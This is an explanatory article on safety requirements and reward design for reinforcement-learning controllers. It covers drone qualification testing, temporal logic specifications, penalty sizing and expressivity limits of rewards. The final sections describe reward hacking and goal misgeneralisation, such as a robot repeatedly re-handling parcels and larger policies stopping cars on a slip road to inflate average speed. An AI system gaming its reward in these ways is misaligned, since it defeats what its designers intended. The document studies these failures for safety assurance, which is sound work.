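Senczyszyn and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery drone that takes off, flies through a forest and lands. The operating requirements set a top speed of 15 metres per second, a minimum separation of 0.25 metres from obstacles, and delivery within 0.5 metres of the target. They identified three hazards: violating the minimum separation, failing to reach the destination, and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. They trained the policy for 20 million time steps and divided the mission into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing.

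The published results cover obstacle avoidance. The drone started on one side of a tree and had to reach a target on the other. The team flew 20 trials in each condition.

| Wind (metres per second) | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90 per cent. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong size. They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second.

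The results do not support that conclusion. By the arithmetic of failure-free testing, 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of almost 14 per cent. More seriously, the drone broke the 0.25-metre limit even in calm air with one tree. Those flights counted as successes because the drone reached its target without a crash. The separation requirement was sound, and the team's own hazard analysis lists a breach of it as a hazard, but the measure of success did not include it.

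The team then added a penalty for flying too close and trained the drone for a further three million steps at each wind level. The 2026 paper does not report the outcome. In earlier slides, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) reported that success rose from 55 to 95 per cent after they added wind to the curriculum. If they again flew 20 trials, successes rose from 11 to 19, more than luck would easily explain. This shows that the drone learned to handle a disturbance it had practised, but it is little evidence of how the drone would handle disturbances the team did not think of.

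The two accounts also disagree in places. The slides label the 55 per cent condition "heavy wind", but the paper calls it medium wind and gives 40 per cent for heavy wind. The drone kept its minimum separation in calm air according to the slides, but not according to the paper. A regulator would need the flight records to settle either point.

*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (2026), the same team's conference paper on drone landing, found that failure rates rose by up to 60 per cent under combined disturbances when the policy lacked suitable training. Testing one disturbance at a time, as in the wind table, would not reveal this effect.

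### Rules about sequences

Most of these requirements concern what happens over time. Whether a brake command is late, for example, depends on when touchdown occurred, so a checker needs some memory of earlier events.

Checking a safety rule often takes little memory. To check that a delivery vehicle spends no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, a program needs 22 memory states, one for each count from 0 to 20 and one for "limit exceeded". Theorists call a safety rule regular if a checker with a fixed, finite number of memory states can detect every violation. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a reinforcement learning method designed specifically for regular rules, including rules that depend on history as well as the current state.

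Temporal logic provides a precise notation for rules about sequences. Suppose the drone's engineers want a rule for recovering from a breach of minimum separation. The hazard analysis only requires that the drone detect the breach and take measures to prevent a collision, which a tester cannot check. With some invented numbers, the rule might become:

*Whenever the drone is less than 0.25 metres from an obstacle, it must be at least 0.5 metres away within two seconds.*

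Linear temporal logic, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying programs, builds formulas from statements that are true or false at each step. Let "near" mean closer than 0.25 metres and "clear" mean at least 0.5 metres away. With G for "always", F for "eventually" and an arrow for "if … then", a first attempt is:

G(near → F clear)

This formula has no deadline, so a drone that hovered beside a tree for an hour before moving away would satisfy it. If the controller makes one decision per second, the engineers can use X, for "at the next step", to add the deadline:

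G(near → (X clear or XX clear))

At 50 decisions per second, the same formula would need 100 alternatives. In a thesis on STPA for software, Abdulkhaleq developed an algorithm that turns STPA results into safety constraints and then into linear temporal logic, so engineers do not have to write every formula by hand.

Signal temporal logic works directly with measured quantities and real time. If d is the distance in metres and the rule covers the first four seconds of a manoeuvre, it becomes:

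G_[0,4] (d < 0.25 → F_[0,2] d ≥ 0.5)

Formalising a requirement can expose a choice that was not obvious in the English. The brake controller must not stop braking before the aircraft reaches taxi speed, which an engineer might write as "braking U taxi speed", where U means "until". *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines "until" so that the second condition must also come true within the time window. The formula therefore requires the aircraft to slow to taxi speed within that window, but the English sentence does not. On an icy runway, a controller could brake continuously, as the sentence requires, and still violate the formula because the aircraft did not slow in time.

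### Measuring how well a rule holds

Signal temporal logic also defines a robustness value, which measures the margin by which a recorded run satisfies a rule. For "d ≥ 0.5" at one moment, the value is d − 0.5. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over its time window, and "eventually" takes the largest.

The recovery rule, "if near, then clear within two seconds", is equivalent to "not near, or clear within two seconds". Its value at each moment is therefore the larger of d − 0.25 and m − 0.5, where m is the greatest distance from that moment until two seconds later. Here is the calculation for an invented flight with one reading per second.

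| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d (metres) | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| d − 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | | |
| Greatest d within two seconds, minus 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | | |
| Larger of the two | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | | |

"Always" takes the smallest number in the last row, so the robustness value is 0.05. The drone came too close at two seconds but recovered in time, with five centimetres to spare. If the reading at four seconds had been 0.45 instead of 0.55, the value would have been −0.05 and the drone would have broken the rule.

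*Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) interprets the size of the value as a distance from the boundary between satisfying and violating the rule. In this example, every distance reading could be wrong by almost five centimetres and the rule would still hold. This helps a tester who knows the sensor's accuracy. Some researchers also use the value as a training reward, as in *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022).

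The number has limits as a safety measure. It reflects only the worst moment, so a flight with one narrow escape can score the same as a flight with ten. If a specification combines a distance rule with a speed rule, the score is the smaller of the two values, even though one is in metres and the other in metres per second. With one reading per second, the drone could also touch a branch between readings without affecting the score.

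### Limits on the probability of failure

Few engineers could promise that a drone will never break a rule, whatever the weather. Probabilistic computation tree logic, which Hansson and Jonsson introduced in 1994, lets them limit the probability instead. The delivery vehicle's limit of one collision in ten missions would be:

P≤0.1 [F collision]

This means the probability of an eventual collision must be at most 0.1. Mason, Calinescu and colleagues (2017), in *Assured Reinforcement Learning for Safety-critical Applications*, write requirements in this logic and check them on a simplified model of the task before any detailed learning. In one of their examples, an agent collects flags in a guarded building and risks capture.

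In an invented example, an agent has a 3 per cent chance of capture each time it passes a guarded doorway, and the checking program allows a total risk of up to 10 per cent. On a route through three doorways, the probability of capture is 1 − 0.97³, or about 8.7 per cent, so the program accepts the route. A fourth doorway raises the probability to about 11.5 per cent, and the program rejects the route. These results depend on the 3 per cent figure, and Mason and colleagues warn that if the simplified model is incomplete or inaccurate, the real policy may not be as safe as the one they verified.

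A probability also needs a stated set of conditions. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes the requirement as a contract. For every input that satisfies the assumptions A, the system's output must satisfy the guarantees G. As nobody can prove this for all inputs of a realistic system, Burton replaces it with a minimum probability:

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ acceptance criterion

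Burton developed the contract for networks that learn from labelled examples, but expects the principles to carry over to reinforcement learning. For a learned controller, G would usually have to describe a whole run instead of a single output. For example, A could be "wind below 4.5 metres per second and trees of a known size", and G the recovery rule. The probability again depends on how often each condition occurs. Burton notes that nobody can know this perfectly for a complex system such as an automated car.

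### When nobody can specify the whole task

It seems odd to demand a specification from engineers who turn to learning because they cannot write down what the controller should do. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what its explicit specification states. It traces the gap to an unpredictable environment, the system's own complexity, and the transfer of decisions that used to rely on human judgement. A driverless car in a city, for example, has no backup driver, so its specification must cover what to do even when no completely safe option remains.

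With reinforcement learning, the car could learn from experience what nobody could write down. Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the difficulty from specifying the intended behaviour to demonstrating that the learned behaviour matches an intention engineers have never fully stated.

A safety requirement doesn't have to describe the whole task. For example, a rule that a drone must stay 0.25 metres away from a tree doesn't specify the drone's path, but anyone can check it by measuring the distance. Burton (2022) considers a complete specification of correct outputs infeasible for all but trivial uses of machine learning, and therefore expresses safety as constraints on behaviour. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) places specifications on a scale that starts at level 0, with no safety specification. Level 3 has hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to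 formalise, and level 6 has hand-written rules for comprehensive safety. According to the paper, writing such rules is routine in automated controller design but becomes harder as a system's setting becomes more open-ended.

The answer works well for the drone, because a sensor can measure the distance in "Keep 0.25 metres away". It works less well for the city car, because a rule about pedestrians needs much more work. According to Burton, engineers must define, among other things, what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance the system must detect one, how much of the person can be hidden, and how many consecutive mistakes the system may make before the car does something unsafe.

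Partial rules can also leave out something important. A drone that never takes off satisfies a rule about keeping its distance from trees, which is one reason to list "fails to reach the destination" as a hazard too. A specification insufficiency is such a gap or mistake in the requirements. Burton regards an argument that the requirements contain no significant insufficiencies as an essential part of assurance, but does not cover its details. The argument is part of validation, so testing the policy against the written rules cannot supply it. Burton and colleagues observe that the evidence usually comes from systematic reviews of the requirements and representative field trials, both of which become harder as the environment becomes less predictable.

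Engineers can reduce the problem by restricting the operating domain. Burton and colleagues describe automated cars that operate only on certain stretches of motorway, in limited weather and without overtaking, and others that stay within carefully mapped parts of a city. Such restrictions make the vehicle less useful and add requirements. A drone whose safety rules hold only in wind below 4.5 metres per second needs a way to measure the wind and a rule for what to do if the wind rises above that limit during a flight.

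## What is lost when a requirement becomes a reward function?

A requirement such as "no more than one delivery in 200 may involve a collision" sets a limit, whereas a reward function assigns rewards and penalties to outcomes, and the learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest total. The figure of one in 200 appears nowhere in the reward, so whether the trained policy stays within the limit depends on the sizes of the rewards and penalties and on the training environment.

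Take an invented warehouse robot that pays 1 for every step and C for every collision. It has two routes to the packing station. Route A takes 20 steps through a busy aisle, with a 2 per cent risk of collision. Route B takes 35 steps around the edge, with a 0.1 per cent risk. The requirement allows 0.5 per cent, so only route B complies. The expected costs are:

Route A: 20 + 0.02C

Route B: 35 + 0.001C

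Route A has the lower expected penalty when 0.019C is less than 15, or when C is below about 789. An engineer who sets C at 1,000 gets a robot that takes route B, which has an expected penalty of 36, compared with 40 for route A. Then new shelves in the warehouse lengthen route B to 60 steps. The risks and the requirement stay the same, but route A now has the lower expected penalty when C is below about 2,105. If the engineer retrains the robot with the old reward, it takes route A through the busy aisle, because the expected penalty is still 40 there but is now 61 on route B. The robot then collides four times as often as the requirement allows.

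A reviewer could not have caught this from the formula alone, because the penalty of 1,000 was adequate for the old layout but too small for the new one.

### Why not make the penalty enormous?

Suppose that each delivery also earns a reward of 100, and that the robot can stay parked without penalty. A route of n steps with collision risk r is then worth 100 − n − rC. If C is 20,000, the expected collision penalty exceeds the delivery reward whenever r is above 0.5 per cent. The best policy will never use a forbidden route, whatever the layout, because staying parked is always worth more.

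The robot also becomes less useful. A 35-step route with a risk of 0.4 per cent meets the requirement, but it is worth 65 − 80 = −15, so the robot stays parked. With C at 1,000, however, the robot would take a 35-step route with a risk of up to 6.5 per cent if it had no better option. Bragg and Habli (2018) make the same point more generally in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, where they say that over-protective rewards and costs limit the benefit of learning, while overly liberal ones may greatly increase the risk. Mason and colleagues add that engineers find the size of a penalty by trial and error, especially when safety conflicts with the mission.

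A penalty also has no effect on learning until a collision happens. After 50 trips on route A, there is still a 36 per cent chance that the robot has not collided once. In that case, it has learned only that the route takes 20 steps, whether C is 1,000 or a million.

### The crash rates that driving rewards allowed

Research on automated driving shows how engineers have weighted different outcomes in practice. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive, and examined ten closely, mostly by writing to the researchers. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the total reward, G, for a car that stays parked, a car that arrives safely and a car that crashes halfway.

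Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher total than staying parked. To see how much risk each reward allowed, Knox and colleagues looked for the probability of success, p, at which setting out is worth exactly as much as not going:

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

At that point the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, and the crash adds half a trip. Multiplying the total by the length of the route gives a distance per collision, which can be compared with the records of human drivers. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

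The teenage figure is a rough estimate, made by multiplying the age group's crash rate by 37 to account for alcohol. One of the nine rewards came from work on a racing game, where crashes matter less. The calculation also shows how much crashing the rewards would allow, and a trained car may crash less. Even so, a factor of 2,000 is large enough to allow for considerable error.

An untrained controller crashes constantly, so a realistic crash penalty could teach it to stay parked before it has learned to drive. To avoid this without keeping the penalty low throughout training, Knox and colleagues suggest beginning with a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

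They turned their experience into eight checks, applied here to the warehouse robot.

| Check | What a reviewer might find |
|---|---|
| Unsafe hints | The reward pays the robot to stay in the middle of the aisle, which is advice on how to drive and not a result anybody wants. |
| Wrong order | A crash halfway earns more than staying parked. |
| Wrong risk tolerance | A delivery is still worth making at a collision risk of 6.5 per cent, although the limit is 0.5. |
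| Loopholes | The trained robot drives in circles because each lap earns a payment for progress. |
| Missing results | Dropping a parcel costs nothing. |
| Double counting | The robot pays for a collision and again for the repair. |
| Trial and error | The engineer adjusted C until the trained robot looked right. |
| Incomplete description | The documents give C but not the length of a time step. |

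A problem in the top four rows is a fault in the reward, while one in the bottom four is a warning to investigate. Omitting the step length matters because the size of the penalty needed depends on it. If the control loop runs twice as fast and the engineer still subtracts 1 per step, the routes of 20 and 35 steps become 40 and 70. The smallest adequate penalty then doubles to about 1,579, and the engineer's 1,000 is again too small. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending a run.

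All eight teams that explained how they designed their rewards used trial and error. They trained a car, watched it drive, and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. Knox and colleagues object that the resulting reward may suit only the algorithm, training time and conditions of those trials. An engineer has good reason to change a reward after watching a robot and realising that the reward omits something important, but raising C until the robot takes route B tunes the reward to one layout.

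Part of the difficulty is that engineers have no common unit for delay, fuel and injury. Knox and colleagues suggest using money. US government agencies already put a value on small reductions in the risk of death, and in 2020 the Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per expected death prevented. People could at least challenge a penalty calculated this way. But the robot would still use the busy aisle whenever the time saved was worth more than the expected damage, even if the requirement forbade it.

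Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that reward design received too little emphasis in automated driving. It also noted that good driving depends on the region, the weather and the type of road, which makes it harder to justify one set of reward weights for all conditions.

### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

In 13 of the 19 driving papers, the reward clearly included hints about how to drive, such as bonuses for staying near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. This practice, called reward shaping, speeds up learning when the real reward comes only at the end of a long journey, but it can change which policy is best. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

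In lecture slides on reward shaping, Klassen (2016) describes a bicycle that loses 1 point per move until it reaches a goal. If a designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, the bicycle gains 2 by moving forward and loses 1 by moving back. It can then go back and forth forever, gaining 1 point each time. A simulated bicycle behaved similarly in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

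Ng, Harada and Russell solved the problem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. For a move from s to s′, the learner receives the ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. A move to a better state earns a bonus, and moving back repays it. Over a whole run, the discounted hints add up to

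γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

Every term except −Φ(s₀) cancels if the potential is zero wherever the task ends. All policies start from the same state, so the hints change their totals by the same amount and preserve their ranking. A nearly optimal policy therefore also stays nearly optimal. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, such hints affect the updates in the same way as changing the initial estimates of how good each action is.

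Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change to the reward may make a worse policy optimal, except multiplying it by a positive constant or adding a constant to it.

The delivery vehicle's progress term, β(D_{t−1} − D_t), has the right form if Φ is −βD and there is no discounting. The vehicle gains nothing by driving away from the goal and coming back. However, the reward has no separate term for arriving, so the progress term also defines the task.

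Safe shaping also preserves the faults of the original reward. In the new warehouse layout, a penalty of 1,000 makes route A the best choice, so well-designed hints would only help the robot find route A sooner.

### Requirements that no ordinary reward can express

The problems so far have been in choosing the reward values, but for some tasks no values work. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested this for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step.

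They treated a task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy earns the highest possible total and every other policy earns less. In one of their examples, slightly adapted, a robot passes through two aisles and can keep left or right in each. The people who work there don't mind which side it uses, as long as it's the same in both. Let x be the extra reward for keeping right in the first aisle, and y the extra reward for keeping right in the second.

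| First aisle | Second aisle | Acceptable? | Total compared with left, left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Yes | 0 |
| Right | Right | Yes | x + y |
| Left | Right | No | y |
| Right | Left | No | x |

No choice of x and y works. For "left, left" to score higher than both unacceptable policies, x and y must both be negative. But then x + y is lower than either x or y, so "right, right" scores lowest.

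The engineer can fix this by adding the side used in the first aisle to the state, so that the reward in the second aisle can depend on it. Whether a reward can express the requirement therefore depends on what the state records. The problem still matters in practice because a controller's state usually comes from its sensors, which may not record everything a requirement refers to.

A reward also cannot favour one response over another in a situation that the policy never reaches, because neither response affects the total reward. An engineer may still care a great deal about what a robot does if a fault puts it somewhere unexpected. To teach that behaviour, the engineer has to make the situation occur during training.

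Abel and colleagues also generated random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks had no suitable reward. Random sets of policies don't much resemble engineering requirements, so this doesn't show how often the problem will occur in real projects.

Their result about multiple environments is closer to the warehouse example. They proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward that works in all of them. The warehouse does have a single reward that works, since any C above 2,105 makes route B the best route in both layouts, but the engineer has to know about both layouts to choose such a C.

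### When is a reward enough?

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a designer's preferences must be like for a Markov reward to represent them. They consider preferences between histories, which are records of everything that happened, and between gambles over histories. A suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

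- Completeness: the designer can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: the preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if one outcome is better than a second, and the second better than a third, then some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
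- Temporal indifference: putting the same step before two histories may shrink the difference between them, but cannot reverse it.

The last condition gives the discount factor, which measures how much each step shrinks the difference and may vary from step to step. The rule about keeping to one side violates this condition, because "left" is the better continuation after a step on the left and the worse one after a step on the right.

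Safety requirements can easily violate the others. An engineer who believes that no time saving justifies any added risk of collision rejects continuity, because even the smallest chance of a collision makes a fast route worse than a slow, safe one. No finite C represents that view. A limit on the collision rate can violate independence. Bowling and colleagues show this with an abstract decision problem, and it also happens in the warehouse. Suppose that four deliveries in five go through a sealed corridor, which takes 60 steps and carries no risk, and that the limit of 0.5 per cent applies to all deliveries together. If the remaining deliveries use route A, the overall risk is 0.4 per cent, so route A complies and is preferable to route B because it is faster. Without the corridor deliveries, route A would break the limit. The corridor deliveries therefore reverse the choice between A and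 B, even though they are the same whichever route the robot uses for the rest. With a fixed penalty per collision, they could not change which route is better.

The reversal may not be desirable, since people in the busy aisle still face a 2 per cent risk from each robot that passes. The engineer may have meant the limit to apply to each delivery separately. Comparing the requirement with the reward exposes this ambiguity, which is one reason to compare them before training.

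Several separate rewards can express more than a single reward can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of separate rewards characterises it. Constrained learning methods use this added expressiveness by keeping the collision count apart from the delivery reward.

### Rewards with a memory

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines a reward machine as a reward function with a small memory. The machine has a finite set of memory states, a starting state, a rule for updating the memory after each step, and a rule for setting the reward in each memory state.

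The delivery vehicle's limit of 20 unsafe steps fits this form well. The machine can count unsafe steps in its memory, so it can give no penalty for the first 20 and a large penalty for the twenty-first. The policy can respond to the count only if it also receives the count as an input, so the learning algorithm trains on pairs of an ordinary state and a memory state.

This restores a small part of the trace between requirement and implementation. A reviewer can follow the number 20 from the requirement to the reward machine, and then to a counter in the delivered vehicle. The network's weights are as opaque as before, and the engineer still has to decide how large the final penalty should be relative to the reward for progress.

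Engineers can also generate the memory from a formula in temporal logic, the notation for rules about sequences. Alur and colleagues describe the usual procedure:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton, a checker with finite memory that recognises the runs that satisfy it.
2. Combine the automaton with the environment, so that the learner sees both states.
3. Attach rewards to the combined steps, so that a high total corresponds at least roughly to satisfying the formula.
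4. Run an ordinary learning algorithm.

A tester can then use the same formula to check the finished policy without looking at the rewards. If the formula is the whole objective, the designer does not have to choose a penalty for collisions, because the aim is to maximize the probability of satisfying the formula.

### Why the translation fails for rules without a deadline

Attaching rewards to a requirement is difficult because the rewards can favour a different behaviour. Suppose the rule is "eventually reach the goal", and reaching it gives a reward of 1 with a discount factor of 0.99. A quick route reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a trap. A slow route has only a 1 per cent chance of success at each step, but it has no trap, so the robot is certain to reach the goal eventually. The slow route is better under the rule, but its discounted value is only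 about 0.50, against 0.89 for the quick route. The learner therefore chooses the quick route, despite its one-in-ten chance of ending in the trap.

A discount factor of 0.9999 solves this by raising the value of the slow route to about 0.99. But if the chance of success per step then falls to one in 10,000, the value drops back to 0.50. As with the collision penalty, a number that suits one environment fails in another. Alur and colleagues proved that, for "eventually reach the goal" and for "never enter an unsafe state", no discounted reward gives the correct optimal policy for every possible set of transition probabilities, even if the reward can depend on the entire history.

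Designers can use the long-run average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. Alur and colleagues showed that this works for both of those rules, but left open whether it works for temporal logic in general. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) showed that every formula of linear temporal logic can be translated to average rewards if the reward has a finite memory, but not in general if it has none. The paper also proved that an algorithm can learn such objectives in the limit, which means that its policies approach the best possible performance as training continues forever. This result does not guarantee how well a policy performs when training stops after a finite time.

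In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) studied when a developer can guarantee, with a chosen level of confidence, that a policy will be within a chosen margin of the best possible after a number of training samples known in advance. They proved that such a guarantee can hold in every environment only for formulas that can always be judged true or false within some fixed number of steps. This includes "avoid the obstacle for 500 steps" but excludes "always avoid the obstacle" and "eventually reach the goal".

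The reason is easiest to see with a robot that has two buttons. One takes it to the goal and the other to a trap, but on each press the chosen button works only with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. Until the robot has seen a button work, it can only guess which is which. The probability of seeing this at least once in N presses is at most

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million, 10,000 presses give the robot about a 1 per cent chance of learning anything. To be confident of the right choice with probability 1 − δ, it needs at least

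N = ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

presses. For 95 per cent confidence, that is about 2.3/p, or 2.3 million. The developer does not know p, so no number fixed in advance is enough. The formula closely resembles the 3/n rule for failure-free testing, and for much the same reason: neither a learner nor a tester can rule out events too rare to have appeared yet. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on this problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, the training needed for a 90 per cent chance of a good policy rose steeply as p fell.

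Alur and colleagues independently proved a similar result for safety rules and identified the cause. If a rule must hold forever, a tiny error in the estimated transition probabilities can make the wrong policy look best. In their example, the policy that is optimal under the slightly wrong estimates is certain to break the rule in the real environment. Discounted rewards avoid this problem because they give little weight to the distant future. A designer who replaces "always" with a discounted sum therefore gets an objective that an algorithm can learn reliably but that is not quite the original requirement.

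These results are less damaging than they sound for many controllers, because deliveries and flights end and an engineer can usually put a deadline in the rule. The drone's rule already has one, since it requires the drone to regain its distance within two seconds. However, the favourable half of the theorem by Yang and colleagues assumes a finite number of states, so it does not directly cover the delivery vehicle, whose 48 range readings vary continuously.

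An engineer who cannot add a deadline may still obtain a guarantee by declaring the smallest transition probability in the environment, which in the button example would be a lower limit on p. This figure belongs in the safety argument alongside the reward, and the engineer would have to justify it with evidence about the environment.

### Generating and checking rewards automatically

Writing rewards by hand is error-prone, and a program might do it better. Abel and colleagues supply one for small environments. The user lists the acceptable policies, and the program calculates how often each would visit each state. It does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. It then solves a set of linear equations and inequalities to find rewards that make the acceptable policies score highest, or reports that no such rewards exist. It can also look for one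 reward function that works across a list of environments, which is what the warehouse engineer needed.

One experiment used a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35 per cent chance of slipping sideways. The user wanted the robot to be extremely cautious near the fire, and wrote out two complete policies that would be acceptable. With a reward generated from those policies, the robot learned one of them exactly. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. The method is hard to apply to a real machine, because users can rarely write out complete acceptable policies for one.

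Other methods infer a reward from human demonstrations or from people's choices between pairs of runs. Knox and colleagues note that nobody can fully evaluate the inferred reward without already knowing the right one, and they consider blind trust in it unacceptable for safety-critical uses. Their own checks offer a partial test, because a reviewer can compare the rewards for a crash and a parked car whether a person or a program produced the reward function. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025) appears from its title to automate work on the specification itself, but somebody still needs to confirm that the refined specification matches what the engineers meant.

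Simple manual checks can catch many problems before training. In the drone study by Senczyszyn and colleagues, comparing the list of requirements with the terms of the reward could have revealed that there was no penalty for flying too close to a tree.

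## Can a good reward still produce an unsafe controller?

Adding the missing penalty to the drone's reward before training would have helped but would not have guaranteed a safe drone. Several policies may earn the same high score in training and behave differently elsewhere, and the reward never scores their behavior in situations that don't come up in training.

A learned controller can therefore go wrong in three ways, shown here for an invented warehouse robot.

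| What went wrong | What the robot does | Its score on the training reward at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| The reward is wrong | The reward counts parcels taken off the shelf, so the robot takes one down, puts it back and takes it down again. | High |
| The policy learned another goal | In training, the packing station always stood under a lamp. Someone moves the station, and the robot drives to the lamp. | Low |
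| Training missed a situation | The robot trained on dry floors and skids on a wet one. | Low |

Handling the same parcel repeatedly is reward hacking, and driving to the lamp is goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use the score to distinguish the two, as in the last column. The skidding robot also scores badly, but it has lost its skill, whereas the robot under the lamp drove there competently. Each problem needs its own remedy. Correcting the parcel formula does not stop a robot from driving to the lamp, and practice on wet floors does not prevent that or the repeated handling of parcels.

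### When can a policy exploit a reward?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) its expected return under another. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

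J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Let J₁ be the expected return under the proxy reward, which is the one in the code, and J₂ the expected return under the true reward, which is what the designers care about. If changing the policy from π to π′ raises J₁ but lowers J₂, the change looks like progress in the training log even though it makes the controller worse.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between. The kitchen is worth only 1, so omitting it cannot reverse a difference of one whole room. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more to the owner.

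Even the better proxy fails once the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 under both rewards. A policy that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. More generally, Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all policies that may randomise, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them rates all policies equally. Restricting the policies to those with near-optimal proxy scores does not help.

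The proof is short for policies that may choose between plans at random before they start. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both. Under each reward, some mixture of these two policies has the same value as any given policy π. Let α be the best policy's share of that mixture under the first reward, and β its share under the second. If α and β differ, a mixture with a share halfway between them has a higher value than π under one reward and a lower value under the other, which would make the pair hackable. So α and β must be equal for every π, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

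A regulator who insisted on an unhackable reward would have to reject almost every reward ever written. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and point out that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking in practice. Their definition also counts behaviour that scores badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, which is seldom a danger. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition that is easier to use in a safety argument. Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Controllers often replace a human operator or an older control law, so a base policy is usually available.

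### Stronger learners and flawed rewards

Before 2022, most evidence of reward hacking came from anecdotes, such as one about a simulated racing boat that circled to collect bonuses. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was the first systematic study. It tested nine flawed rewards across four simulated tasks: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Some rewards gave a goal too little weight, some measured the wrong quantity, and one covered only part of the road. The networks trained on these rewards varied in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

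In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned less true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden. In one traffic task, where cars had to join a motorway, the aim was to keep journeys short, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway never had to brake. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped cars never completed their journeys.

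Factors besides network size also mattered. In a traffic task, letting the policy choose its acceleration more finely lowered the true reward but barely changed the proxy. In the COVID task, more testing of the population gave the policy better information, but its results were slightly worse. Upgrading a sensor or speeding up a control loop may therefore turn a tolerable flaw in the reward into a serious one.

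A statistical comparison between the reward and the requirement would have given little warning. In most of the tasks, including some where hacking occurred, the proxy and the true reward rose and fell together across sampled runs. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of their detectors did little better than guessing on at least one task.

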